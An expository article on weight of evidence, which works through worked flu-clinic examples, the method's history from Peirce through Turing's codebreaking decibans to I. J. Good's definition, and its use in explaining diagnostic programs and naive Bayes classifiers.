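# Weight of Evidence as an Explanation of Machine Learning Predictions

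## Odds, likelihoods and the explanation of a single prediction

Weight of evidence measures how far an observation shifts the odds between two hypotheses. Alan Turing used it in codebreaking during the Second World War, and the statistician I. J. Good developed it over the following decades. Since 2019, machine learning researchers have used it to explain why a model gave a particular answer, by breaking the answer into amounts of support for and against each possibility. The probability theory behind the method is elementary, and one medical example is enough to introduce it.

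### Explaining one prediction

A classifier is a program that assigns a case to one of several classes based on the case's features, such as a patient's temperature or the age of a house. Most classifiers compute a probability for each class and predict the most probable one. Some, such as a short list of rules, are simple enough for a person to follow. But a neural network may carry out millions of multiplications to make a single prediction, and nobody can work out the reasons for the prediction from the arithmetic.

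A developer looking for faults in a model may want to know how it behaves in general and which features affect its predictions on average. A doctor wants to know why the model gave a particular answer for a particular patient. The chapter *Methods Overview* in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* calls methods for the first task global and methods for the second local. Their answers can differ a good deal. For example, a hospital's model may depend heavily on age across thousands of patients, while temperature may determine the prediction for one patient of average age.

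Weight of evidence is a local method. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, observe that most local methods replace the question of why a model predicted a certain output with the narrower question of how much each feature's value contributed. A feature-attribution score is a number that measures this contribution for one feature and one prediction, and LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for computing such scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that every method that splits a prediction into a sum of such scores measures the contributions against some reference point, such as the average input, so a reader who does not know the reference learns little from a score.

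### Odds and Bayes' rule

Suppose one in ten patients who come to a clinic has flu. Before anyone examines a patient, the probability of flu is 0.1. This is the prior probability, or prior, which is the probability of a hypothesis before considering the evidence. The probability afterwards is the posterior.

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its alternative. Flu has a probability of 0.1, so its odds are 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, about −2.197 for flu. Log-odds of zero mean that a hypothesis and its alternative are equally probable. The scale is symmetrical around zero, so a probability of 0.9 corresponds to log-odds of about +2.197.

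Now the doctor finds that the patient has a fever. In this clinic, the probability of fever is 0.8 for flu patients and 0.2 for the others. These are the likelihoods of the evidence under each hypothesis. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, also known as the Bayes factor. Here it is 4, because fever is four times as common among flu patients as among the others.

Bayes' rule connects these quantities. There are two ways to calculate the probability that a patient has both flu and a fever. One can multiply the probability of fever by the probability of flu given fever, or multiply the probability of flu by the probability of fever given flu. The results must be equal, and rearranging them gives the familiar form of the rule, in which the vertical bar stands for "given":

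P(flu | fever) = P(fever | flu) × P(flu) / P(fever)

The same equation holds with "not flu" in place of "flu". Dividing one equation by the other removes P(fever), which appears in both:

P(flu | fever) / P(not flu | fever) = [P(flu) / P(not flu)] × [P(fever | flu) / P(fever | not flu)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, ratios of this kind are preferable in practice because the overall probability of the evidence is usually the hardest term to evaluate. The odds form also separates the contribution of the evidence from the prior odds, since the evidence enters only through the likelihood ratio.

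For the feverish patient, the posterior odds are 0.111 × 4, or about 0.444, and the probability of flu is about 0.31. The doctor then notes that the patient has no cough. Cough is absent in 0.2 of flu patients and 0.6 of the others, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and counts against flu. Multiplying again, which is valid only under an assumption about how the two signs are related, lowers the posterior odds to about 0.148 and the probability to about 0.13.

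| What the doctor knows | Odds of flu | Log-odds of flu | Probability of flu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.111 | −2.197 | 0.10 |
| Fever | 0.444 | −0.811 | 0.31 |
| Fever and no cough | 0.148 | −1.910 | 0.13 |

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have flu and 900 do not. Fever occurs in 80 of the patients with flu and 180 of those without it. A fifth of the 80, or 16, have no cough, as do three fifths of the 180, or 108. So 124 patients have a fever but no cough, and 16 of them, or about 13 per cent, have flu.

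Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 4 is about 1.386 and the logarithm of 1/3 is about −1.099, and adding both to the prior log-odds of −2.197 gives −1.910. Each of the two added terms is a weight of evidence. People may find this scale natural. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues cite older psychological studies in which people's stated confidence was proportional to log-odds and people showed less bias when answering in log-odds than on a linear scale.

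The figure of 0.2 for fever given "not flu" is an average over patients with colds, bronchitis, sprained ankles and so on, so it depends on who comes to the clinic. If more people with bronchitis came, the figure would probably rise and the likelihood ratio would fall, even though nothing about flu had changed. The clinic can at least estimate the figure by counting its patients. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when the alternative includes possibilities that nobody has thought of yet, the likelihood of the evidence will almost never have a value that anyone can calculate.

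### Conditional independence

The second multiplication applied the figures for cough to people who already had a fever, but those figures describe all flu patients and all other patients, with or without a fever. This step is valid if fever and cough are conditionally independent given the class. That means flu patients with a fever have a cough exactly as often as flu patients without a fever, and the same is true among patients who do not have flu.

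The two signs are conditionally independent, but they are still related in the clinic as a whole. Of all patients, 56 per cent have no cough, compared with about 48 per cent of those with a fever, because feverish patients are more likely to have flu and flu patients usually cough.

Suppose the assumption fails because many of the feverish patients without flu have bronchitis, so that only 30 per cent of this group have no cough, rather than the 60 per cent assumed earlier. Then 54 of the 180 have no cough, and the probability of flu for a patient with both signs is 16 out of 70, or about 0.23, well above the earlier 0.13. Fever and absence of cough can still each be as common in each class as before, so the figures for single signs are not enough to distinguish the two situations.

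Terner, Petersen and Wang (2025), in *Discriminative classification with generative features*, call conditional independence a strong assumption that generally does not hold in practice. Their classifier starts from the same logarithms of likelihood ratios, one for each feature, but multiplies each by a coefficient fitted to the data. Under conditional independence, every coefficient would be one. Terner and colleagues note that the right coefficient is negative in many cases, so a feature that favours a class on its own can count against it when considered with other features.

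### Models of the features and models of the class

The clinic calculation started with how common each sign is in each class and worked back to the class. A model that works this way is called generative. It estimates P(features | class) and the prior P(class), then applies Bayes' rule. If it also assumes that all features are conditionally independent given the class, it is a naive Bayes classifier. A discriminative model estimates P(class | features) directly, without estimating, for example, how often flu patients have a fever. The standard example is logistic regression, which sets the log-odds of a class equal to a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, using the weights that best fit the known cases.

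A good argument for preferring discriminative models is that someone who only needs the class has no reason to model the features as well. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) tests this preference by comparing naive Bayes with logistic regression, in theory and in 15 experiments on public datasets. Given enough training cases, logistic regression reaches an error at least as low as that of naive Bayes. But naive Bayes can approach its own limiting error with far fewer cases, so it may well be more accurate when cases are few. Ng and Jordan showed that, under certain conditions, the number of cases naive Bayes needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number logistic regression needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

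The difference also affects explanation. Neural networks and random forests, which Alvarez-Melis and colleagues count among the complex models in very wide use, are normally discriminative when used as classifiers. A discriminative model of the clinic would take "fever, no cough" as input and output a probability of 0.13. Anyone who also knows the prior can divide the posterior odds of 0.148 by the prior odds of 0.111 to get a likelihood ratio of about 1.33 for the two signs together. But the output does not show that this ratio is the product of 4 for the fever and 1/3 for the missing cough. Finding these factors requires estimating likelihoods that the model never computed.

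### Base-rate neglect

A likelihood ratio of 1.33 is greater than one, so the two signs together slightly favour flu. Yet the correct prediction for this patient is "not flu", with a probability of 0.87, because the prior probability of flu among the clinic's patients was low. Someone who ignored the prior, and so treated flu and its alternative as equally probable at the start, would calculate odds of 1.33 and a probability of 0.57 for flu, and would make the opposite diagnosis.

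Psychologists call this habit base-rate neglect, the base rate being the frequency of a condition in the relevant population. With fever alone the error is larger: a person who neglects the base rate will put the probability of flu at 0.8 when it is 0.31. (Another mistake leads to the same 0.8, which is to read "80 per cent of flu patients have a fever" as "80 per cent of feverish patients have flu". The two errors coincide here only because the two likelihoods of fever happen to add up to one.)

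Medically trained people also often overestimate the chance of disease after a positive test. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reviews a study in which Casscells and colleagues asked them about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a false positive rate of 5 per cent. They had to give the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease. If the test detects every real case, the likelihood ratio is 20 and the answer is about 2 per cent. Only 18 per cent of the respondents gave that answer, while 45 per cent answered "95%". *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) put nearly the same question to 553 American primary care practitioners, and their median answer was 95 per cent.

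Base-rate neglect explains only part of the error. Morgan and colleagues also described realistic cases and asked practitioners for the probability of disease before and after a test. Dividing the odds after the test by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio that each practitioner had in effect applied. For urine cultures, the median ratio was 9, which matches the research literature. But the practitioners had started from a median prior of 20 per cent for a patient whose real probability of a urinary tract infection was at most 1 per cent, so their final estimates were far too high. For exercise stress tests, the ratio itself was too high, at 21 rather than the 2 to 2.7 that the evidence supports. Johnson and Tubau add that base-rate neglect has been criticised as a general explanation of such errors, because the typical mistake changes with the wording of the question, and some people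 report the base rate and ignore the test.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues argue that because people neglect base rates, an explanation of a prediction should show the prior separately from the evidence. They say that many methods do not display the prior at all, and that even those that display it still explain the posterior probability, which mixes the prior with the patient's own features. The argument seems right as far as it goes, since nobody can allow for a prior they cannot see. But both surveys printed the prevalence of the disease in the question, and most people still went wrong. The form of the numbers appears to matter as well. When Cosmides and Tooby restated the Casscells problem as counts of people, 72 per cent of their respondents, a different group from the original, solved it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compared the two formats across a range of problems and found success rates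 near 50 per cent with counts and 16 per cent with probabilities.

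## How weight of evidence was defined, from Peirce to Good (1878–1985)

In 1878 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published an essay on the probability of induction, in which he looked for a quantity that could measure the strength of belief. He started from the odds of an event, the number of favourable cases divided by the number of unfavourable ones, which he called its chance. He argued that belief should be zero at an even chance, grow without limit as the chance grows, and turn into a contrary belief below an even chance. He also wanted two independent arguments together to produce the sum of the beliefs that each would produce alone. Since the chances of independent arguments multiply, the only quantity that fits is the logarithm of the chance.

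Peirce's example has two rules for answering yes-or-no questions. One is right 81 times in 100 and the other 93 times in 100, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, the odds that they are right are 81/19 × 93/7, or about 57 to 1. The natural logarithms of the two odds, 1.45 and 2.59, add up to 4.04. When arguments conflict, one adds up those in favour and subtracts those against, and Peirce said belief ought in this sense to be proportional to the "weight of evidence".

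This calculation does not include a prior. The logarithm of the chance measures the final belief, which equals the contribution of the arguments only if the odds were even to begin with. Peirce was also describing a view that he went on to criticise. He imagined that someone takes one bean at random from a large bag and hides it. If the next twenty beans drawn are all black, one can be fairly confident that the hidden bean is black too. If instead 1,010 black beans and 990 white ones are drawn, the chance is about even. Yet the rule of adding and subtracting gives the same belief in both cases, because black is ahead by twenty each time.

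I. J. Good changed his mind about how much credit Peirce deserved. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979), he wrote that the logarithm of the Bayes factor was already in Peirce's essay. In his survey *Weight of Evidence* (1985), he concluded more cautiously that Peirce had used a special case of it.

### Turing and the deciban

Alan Turing did not know of Peirce's essay when he began using the same logarithm in 1940 or 1941. He was then in charge of Hut 8, the section of Britain's wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park that worked on German naval messages. Good, who had just finished a doctorate in pure mathematics, joined him in May 1941 and became his main statistical assistant.

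The German navy enciphered its messages on Enigma machines, in which three rotating wheels changed the cipher alphabet with every letter. As Zabell (2023) explains in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, the navy chose the three wheels from a set of eight, which allowed 336 arrangements. The codebreakers' search machine, the bombe, took about 20 minutes to test one arrangement, so testing them all would have taken one machine 112 hours. Turing invented a pencil-and-paper procedure, Banburismus, that could in favourable cases identify the right-hand wheel and leave only 42 arrangements to test.

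Banburismus required pairs of messages that the Germans had enciphered, at least in part, with the wheels in the same positions. To find them, the codebreakers laid one message under another, shifted it along and counted the places where the two letters matched. If the wheel positions were unrelated, the letters match about once in 26 places. If the positions were the same, the enciphered letters match wherever the original German letters did, about once in 17 places. A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 26/17, or 1.53, in favour of the same positions, and a mismatch about 0.98.

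Turing added up the logarithms of such ratios. He called the unit for base-10 logarithms a ban, after Banbury, where the sheets for the procedure came from. A tenth of a ban is a deciban, by analogy with the decibel. Ten decibans multiply the odds by 10, and one deciban multiplies them by about 1.26. On the simple count just described, a match scores about 1.8 decibans and a mismatch about −0.09, so an overlap of 100 letters with ten matches scores about 10 decibans. In practice Turing gave extra credit to runs of matching letters, which common words tend to produce.

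The clerks recorded scores to one decimal place until Good suggested working in half-decibans and rounding to whole numbers. According to Zabell, this halved the time that Banburismus took. Good also believed that a deciban or half-deciban was about the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive, though he offered no experiment to support this. A deciban moves even odds to about 5 to 4, and a half-deciban moves them less.

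In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper declassified in 2012, Turing (2015) explains the method to newcomers. One of the paper's examples gives Hitler's age as 52, which dates that passage to 1941 or early 1942. Turing asks whether a man died of heart failure, using figures that he admits are "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". One man in five dies of it, so the prior odds are 1/4, or −6 decibans. The man died in bed, as do two thirds of heart failure cases and a quarter of the others, which scores 4.3 decibans. His father died of heart failure, which scores 3.8, and his bedroom was on the ground floor, which scores 10. These scores total 18.1 decibans, and adding the prior gives 12.1, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure. Turing says that the sum is valid only if the three facts are independent both among men who died of heart failure and among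 men who did not.

### The definition

Good described the measure in his book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* in 1950. Banburismus was still secret, so he credited Turing with the unit but presented it as a loan from acoustics and left out Banbury. In the notation of his later papers, where H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence and O stands for odds, the weight of evidence in favour of H provided by E is

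W(H : E) = log [O(H | E) / O(H)] = log [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The weight of evidence for a hypothesis H is the change in its log-odds, posterior minus prior. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, this equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so one can calculate a weight either from the probabilities of H before and after the evidence or from the likelihoods. A positive weight favours H and a negative one counts against it.

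For the patient with a fever and no cough, the weights are the logarithms of 4 and of 1/3. A weight of 1 in natural logarithms is about 4.34 decibans.

| | Natural logarithms | Decibans |
|---|---|---|
| Prior log-odds of flu | −2.20 | −9.5 |
| Weight of the fever | +1.39 | +6.0 |
| Weight of the missing cough | −1.10 | −4.8 |
| Posterior log-odds of flu | −1.91 | −8.3 |

The two signs together have a total weight of +0.29, or 1.2 decibans, in favour of flu.

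### Why a logarithm

Other formulas also rise when evidence favours a hypothesis and fall when it does not. In the 1985 survey, which draws on a paper of 1968, Good argued for the logarithm from three requirements:

1. The weight depends only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.
2. The posterior probability depends only on the weight and the prior probability.
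3. The weights of successive pieces of evidence add up to the weight of all of them together.

By the second requirement, two pieces of evidence with the same weight must move any given prior to the same posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so the two likelihood ratios must be equal. If the weight also varies continuously with the likelihoods, it must be a function of their ratio alone that either always rises or always falls as the ratio increases, and Good chose one that rises.

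The third requirement determines the shape of the function. When evidence comes in two pieces, the likelihood ratio for the whole is the product of a ratio r for the first piece and a ratio s for the second, so the function w must satisfy w(rs) = w(r) + w(s). It follows that w(1) = 0, w(r²) = 2w(r), w(r³) = 3w(r), and so on. The weight of a single ratio therefore fixes the weights of all its powers, including fractional ones, and an increasing function can fill the remaining gaps in only one way. So w must be a logarithm, and the only choice left is the base, which sets the unit.

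Some rival measures fail only one of these tests. In 1952 the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed dividing the difference between the two likelihoods by their sum. This gives 0.6 for the fever and −0.5 for the missing cough, but about 0.14 for the two together instead of their sum, 0.1. The increase in probability, P(H | E) − P(H), is additive, but Good considered it flawed because it counts a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 the same as a rise from 3/4 to certainty. On the log-odds scale, the first rise is 1.10 and the second is infinite.

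The derivation depends heavily on the first requirement, which keeps the prior out of the weight. Good defended it by saying that he could not see what else could be relevant besides the probability of the evidence given guilt and given innocence. A philosopher who thinks that the same evidence should count for less when a hypothesis is already likely will reject this requirement, so the derivation will prove little to them. However, the requirement is very well suited to separating the evidence from the base rate.

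### Evidence in several pieces

The third requirement has a condition that is easy to overlook. For two pieces of evidence E and F, the rule is

W(H : E and F) = W(H : E) + W(H : F | E)

The last term is the weight of F once E is known, and its likelihoods come from cases in which E holds. If E and F are conditionally independent, as Turing assumed in the heart failure example, this term equals the ordinary weight of F.

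Fever and the missing cough were not independent in the version of the clinic where many feverish patients without flu had bronchitis. Only 30 per cent of the feverish patients without flu had no cough, so the weight of the missing cough among feverish patients is log(0.2/0.3), or −0.41, rather than −1.10. Adding the fever's weight of 1.39 gives a total of 0.98, which leads to the correct probability of 0.23.

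The individual weights depend on the order in which the doctor considers the signs, but the total does not. If the missing cough comes first, its weight is −1.10 again. The fever then has a weight of 2.08, because only a tenth of the patients with neither flu nor a cough have a fever. The total is 0.98, as before. So when features are dependent, the fever has no single contribution until someone chooses an order.

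Using the same evidence twice is an extreme case of dependence. Good (2003), in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence*, points out that the second use has a weight of zero, since the evidence is certain once it is given. He applies this to criminal trials, arguing that jurors should not hold it against the accused that he is in the dock, because the reasons he is there overlap with the evidence they will hear.

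The same rule applies to Peirce's beans. Suppose that every proportion of black beans in the bag is equally probable at the start, an assumption Peirce would not have accepted. The first black bean then has a weight of 0.69 in favour of the hidden bean being black. The second has a weight of 0.41, and the twentieth in an unbroken run has only 0.05, because by then another black bean is expected whatever the colour of the hidden one. The total weight is 3.04 after twenty black beans in a row and 0.02 after 1,010 black and 990 white. Peirce's objection holds against adding equal weights for all the beans, but the weights should not be equal, because the draws are not conditionally independent given the colour of the hidden bean.

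### The contrast hypothesis and the background

So far the alternative to flu has been everything else. Good also defined the weight for one hypothesis H against another, H′:

W(H/H′ : E) = log [P(E | H) / P(E | H′)]

This is the weight one gets by assuming that either H or H′ is true. Suppose a quarter of the clinic's patients without flu have bronchitis. Half of those with bronchitis have a fever, as do a tenth of the rest, so the overall figure for patients without flu is still 0.2. The fever's weight in favour of flu is then 0.47 against bronchitis, 2.08 against the remaining complaints and 1.39 against all the alternatives together. All three numbers are correct, but a doctor choosing between flu and bronchitis needs the first.

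Background information G goes after the vertical bar, as in W(H : E | G), and every probability in the calculation is then conditional on it. Leaving out part of the background can change the result drastically. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz argued that courts should not admit evidence that a husband had battered his wife, because batterers seldom murder their wives. Good replied that in a murder trial the court already knows that somebody killed her. Using the statistics Dershowitz had quoted, Good put the odds that the husband was guilty, before any other evidence, at about 10 to 1 for a man who battered his wife about once a year.

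### Expected weight of evidence

A doctor may want to know how useful a question is likely to be before asking it. For this one can average the weights of all the possible answers, each multiplied by its probability if the hypothesis is true:

Expected weight = sum over results e of P(e | H) × log [P(e | H) / P(e | not H)]

If the patient has flu, taking the temperature will show a fever (weight +1.39) with probability 0.8 and no fever (weight −1.39) with probability 0.2, so its expected weight is 0.83. Asking about a cough has an expected weight of 0.33, so taking the temperature is the better choice if the doctor can do only one.

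The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, applied here to the distributions of results under H and under not H. The sum is never negative, and it is zero only when each result has the same probability under both hypotheses, so evidence points towards the truth on average. Turing told Good this in 1941, though Good notes that the physicist J. Willard Gibbs had used the same inequality in 1902.

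The logarithm matters for this result. Among patients without flu, a temperature reading multiplies the odds of flu by 4 with probability 0.2 and by 1/4 with probability 0.8, so the average factor is 1. Turing proved that the expected likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis is always 1, in any experiment. Averaging the ratios would therefore suggest that the reading provides no evidence, but the expected weight for the same patients is −0.83.

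Turing used expected weights to judge in advance whether Banburismus would work. When the wheel positions are the same, letters match one time in 17 rather than one in 26, so each pair of letters has an expected weight of about 0.02 decibans. Enigma messages had at most 200 letters, so even a complete overlap had an expected weight of only about 4 decibans, too little to identify the right alignment among 50 candidates. Turing therefore also had to score runs of letters.

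Individual results may also be far from the average. Turing found that if the weight in favour of a true hypothesis follows a normal distribution, as it approximately does when many small independent weights are added, its variance is twice its mean when measured in natural logarithms. In decibans, the standard deviation is about three times the square root of the mean. An experiment with an expected weight of 16 decibans, a factor of 40, therefore has a standard deviation of about 12 decibans. One time in six it will produce less than 4 decibans, and about one time in 740 it will favour the wrong hypothesis by more than 100 to 1. Good called this "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics" and mentioned that a false alarm could start a war.

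### Keynes's sense of weight

The economist John Maynard Keynes used the word "weight" differently in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). For Keynes, the weight of an argument is the amount of relevant evidence, whether that evidence supports or undermines the conclusion. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* gives the example of a forecast that tomorrow will not be windy. The forecast lowers the probability of wind but raises the weight of the argument, because we now know more. In Good's sense, the forecast has a negative weight for the hypothesis of wind.

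Peirce had already seen the need for something like Keynes's measure. If about half the beans drawn are black, the chance that the hidden bean is black is even after ten draws or a thousand, but the estimate deserves much more confidence after a thousand. He concluded that expressing a state of belief requires two numbers, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it.

Good thought Keynes's concept "crummy" and compared it to weighing the documents on which the evidence is printed. He pointed out that in ordinary English, the weight of evidence can be against something. One could measure Keynes's concept by adding up the weights and ignoring their signs. For the patient with a fever and no cough, this gives 1.39 + 1.10, or about 2.48, while the signed total is 0.29.

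But that number depends on how the doctor divides up the evidence. If the doctor treats "fever without a cough" as a single finding, the sum of the absolute weights is also 0.29. Good's suggestion is therefore only a rough substitute, and Keynes's question remains reasonable. A total weight near zero may mean that there is hardly any evidence or that there is strong evidence on both sides, and one cannot tell which from Good's measure alone.

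In the discussion of Good's survey, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld said he thought Keynes had been looking for a rule for when to stop collecting evidence, and objected that Good's weight did not provide one. Good agreed that weight alone could not. When to stop also depends on the prior and on what is at stake. For example, a judge may end a hearing because more evidence would not be worth the time.

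Seidenfeld's second objection can be shown with two trials, each of which can succeed or fail. Both succeed with probability 0.05, and both fail with probability 0.05. Otherwise exactly one succeeds, and each is equally likely to be the one. If the first trial succeeds, the odds that both succeed rise from 1/19 to 1/9, while the odds that the second succeeds fall from 1 to 1/9. The two hypotheses are equivalent once the first result is known, yet that result was evidence for one and against the other. Seidenfeld considered this incoherent. Good answered that the hypotheses were not equivalent before the result came in, and that the weight measures the change from that point. His answer is convincing, but it means that a weight without a prior is not a reason to believe or disbelieve a hypothesis.

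### Vague alternatives

The statistician Herman Rubin raised a more serious objection, which affects the denominator of the likelihood ratio. He argued that the probability of the evidence is not well defined when a hypothesis is composite, meaning that it covers several possibilities that give the evidence different probabilities. "Not flu" is composite, and so is nearly every hypothesis of the form "something else".

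Good conceded the point for statisticians who do not assign probabilities to hypotheses, but replied that a Bayesian does assign them and can therefore take an average. To get the likelihood of fever given "not flu", the Bayesian multiplies the likelihood for each other complaint by the share of non-flu patients who have it, then adds the results. For the clinic this is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.2. Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, which the US National Security Agency released in 2011, states the general rule as the theorem of the weighted average of factors. The codebreakers needed this rule because messages came in several types with different letter statistics, and they knew from experience roughly how common each type was.

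The average makes the weight depend on some prior probabilities again. The prior of flu still makes no difference, but the shares of the other complaints do. If bronchitis accounted for three quarters of the patients without flu instead of one quarter, fever given "not flu" would have a probability of 0.4, and the weight of a fever would fall from 1.39 to 0.69. A clinic can count its patients and a codebreaker can count messages, but a jury has no such count of the ways in which an innocent person might come to be accused. In that case, Good's reply defines the number without providing a way to find it.

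The alternative may also include possibilities that nobody has listed. Turing gives an example in which three messages of a new kind all have V as their 17th letter and G as their 18th. He guesses that the prior probability of a rule requiring these letters is one in five million. If the letters were random, the probability of finding them in all three messages would be one in 676³, so the posterior odds are about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. Turing warns that the argument is partly fallacious, because it assumes that the letters are either fixed by a rule or completely random. The cipher might be a simple substitution in which VG stands for a common pair such as TH. Three repetitions would then be much less surprising, and the factor of 676³ would be far too large.

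Good later proposed a way to handle imprecise weights. A juror would state a range for each weight, each range would be treated as a normal distribution, and the distributions for independent pieces of evidence could be added. For alternatives that nobody has considered, he offered only a practical suggestion. If the evidence strongly favors guilt over its rival hypothesis, one can introduce another rival, such as that the accused was framed, and weigh guilt against that.

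## Adding up evidence in diagnostic programs and early classifiers (1984–2008)

If a hospital's records show how often each symptom occurs with and without a disease, a program can give each symptom a weight of evidence and add up the weights. *Statistical and Knowledge-Based Approaches to Clinical Decision-Support Systems* (Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones, 1984) described such a program, the Glasgow Dyspepsia system (GLADYS), for patients with indigestion. GLADYS also used the weights to explain its conclusions, decades before the term "explainable AI" became common.

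Spiegelhalter (1987), in *Probabilistic Expert Systems in Medicine*, observed that developers of medical expert systems had generally rejected formal probability as a way of handling uncertainty. According to Suermondt and Cooper (1993), in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, developers who preferred symbolic rules often claimed that probabilistic reasoning was difficult or even impossible to explain. This was a serious objection, because when Teach and Shortliffe asked physicians in 1981 what a medical program should offer before they would consider using it, their most prominent demand was that it explain its advice.

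### The Glasgow balance sheet

Šutovský (2013), in *Explaining Inference on a Population of Independent Agents Using Bayesian Networks*, describes the explanation in GLADYS as a balance sheet, with findings that support the diagnosis on one side and findings that contradict it on the other. For the patient with a fever and no cough, the fever would be listed in favor of flu at +1.39 and the missing cough against it at −1.10. With this sheet, unlike with the total alone, a doctor can distinguish a lack of evidence from strong findings that conflict.

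Simply adding the weights would count overlapping findings twice, so Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones adjusted them with logistic regression. *Comparison of predictive models for hepatitis C co-infection among HIV patients* gives the formulas for a later adaptation of their method. One first calculates the ordinary weight of evidence of each finding, called its crude weight, with one value for when the finding is present and another for when it is absent. These crude weights then become the inputs of the regression:

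log-odds = α + β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + βₚwₚ

Each fitted coefficient β is a shrinkage factor that multiplies a finding's weight w to give its adjusted weight, βw. Four decades later, Terner and colleagues proposed a classifier of the same form, in which the coefficients equal 1 when the findings are conditionally independent.

For example, suppose the clinic also asks about chills. Of the flu patients, 70 per cent have both fever and chills, 10 per cent have only fever, 10 per cent have only chills and 10 per cent have neither. Of the other patients, 10 per cent have both, 10 per cent have only fever, 10 per cent have only chills and 70 per cent have neither. Each sign then occurs in 80 per cent of flu patients and 20 per cent of the others, so each has a crude weight of 1.39 when present. For a patient with both signs, the crude weights add up to 2.77, which multiplies the odds of flu by 16. But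 the combination is only seven times as common among flu patients as among the others, so the true total weight is 1.95. Multiplying each sign's weight by a shrinkage factor of 0.70 corrects the total for all four combinations. With a prior of one in ten, the crude weights give a patient with both signs a 0.64 probability of flu, and the adjusted weights give the correct 0.44.

The fever's adjusted weight is 0.97, compared with 1.39 for fever alone. If nobody has asked the patient about chills, the fever should count for 1.39, so a score that uses 0.97 and enters zero for the unanswered question will be too low. The adjustment makes the total more accurate, but each weight on the balance sheet then depends on which other questions are in the model.

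In the hepatitis C version, only findings with a crude likelihood ratio of at least 2 or at most 0.5 enter the regression. The researchers then keep those whose adjusted ratio is at least 1.5 or at most 0.67, and round the adjusted weights to whole numbers. Anyone can add up the resulting score by hand, but it is less precise. One point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and rounding can multiply or divide the factor for a single finding by up to 1.65.

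The Glasgow group's short index, presented by Spiegelhalter, Crean and colleagues in *Taking a calculated risk* (1987), used 14 simple questions to estimate the chance that a patient had an ulcer. Medical researchers still use the method. *An electrocardiographic score to predict pulmonary hypertension in children* applies it to electrocardiograms, and *Development of a clinical prediction score for Ebola virus disease screening* (2024) applies it to patients arriving at triage centres in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These scores are mainly for prediction, but anyone who can read the score sheet can also see how each patient's total was calculated.

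### Other diagnostic programs

NESTOR, which Gregory Cooper built in 1984, let the user choose which hypothesis to compare a diagnosis with. As Šutovský explains, its "compare" command showed how the findings changed the ratio between the probabilities of two selected diagnoses, while "critique" compared one diagnosis with all the alternatives. These commands correspond to Good's two forms of the weight of evidence.

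Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, used weights to help the pathologist decide what to look at next. For every possible value of a feature, it drew a bar proportional to the weight for one disease, or group of diseases, against another, given what the pathologist had already reported. A feature with only short bars would hardly help to separate the two. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* reports that the program's developers first tried methods outside decision theory before returning to probability.

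NESTOR was one of the first diagnostic programs based on a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows that represent probabilistic dependence. A finding may affect the diagnosis through a chain of intermediate variables. Madigan and colleagues (1997) drew the weight of evidence as a flow along such a chain. The width of each channel showed how much weight the next variable would carry if its value were known for certain, and a bar inside the channel showed how much the actual findings carried. A thin bar in a wide channel meant that the finding was only weak evidence about a variable that mattered a great deal to the diagnosis.

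Hardly anyone tested such explanations on users. Suermondt and Cooper did so with INSITE, a program that explained the conclusions of Bayesian networks by listing, among other things, the findings for and against them. INSITE measured influence by cross-entropy, the average change in the logarithm of each possible diagnosis's probability, rather than by weight of evidence. They used ALARM, a network of 37 variables for interpreting monitor readings during surgery. Six anaesthesia residents and seven medical students each assessed ten cases, first alone and then with the computer. For half the cases the computer showed only ALARM's probabilities, and for the other half they could also ask INSITE for explanations.

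This gave 65 assessments with explanations and 65 without. After consulting the computer, participants added new incorrect diagnoses to their lists in seven assessments without explanations and in one with them. An anaesthetist judged that participants had become more confident in 31 assessments with explanations and 19 without. Suermondt and Cooper had chosen cases in which ALARM's leading diagnosis was correct, so agreeing with the computer was always right. The results are encouraging for such a small study, but they cannot show whether explanations reduce over-reliance when the computer is wrong.

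### Weights in naive Bayes and Gaussian models

Naive Bayes classifiers need no separate method of explanation. With two classes, such as flu and not flu, the model calculates

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log [P(x₁ | flu) / P(x₁ | not flu)] + log [P(x₂ | flu) / P(x₂ | not flu)] + …

Each logarithm is the weight of evidence of one feature, so the formula for the prediction is already its explanation. The explanation describes the model exactly, even if the model is wrong about the patients. In the version of the clinic with many bronchitis cases, naive Bayes would give the patient with a fever and no cough a probability of 0.13 instead of the correct 0.23. The weights of +1.39 and −1.10 would still correctly explain how the model reached 0.13.

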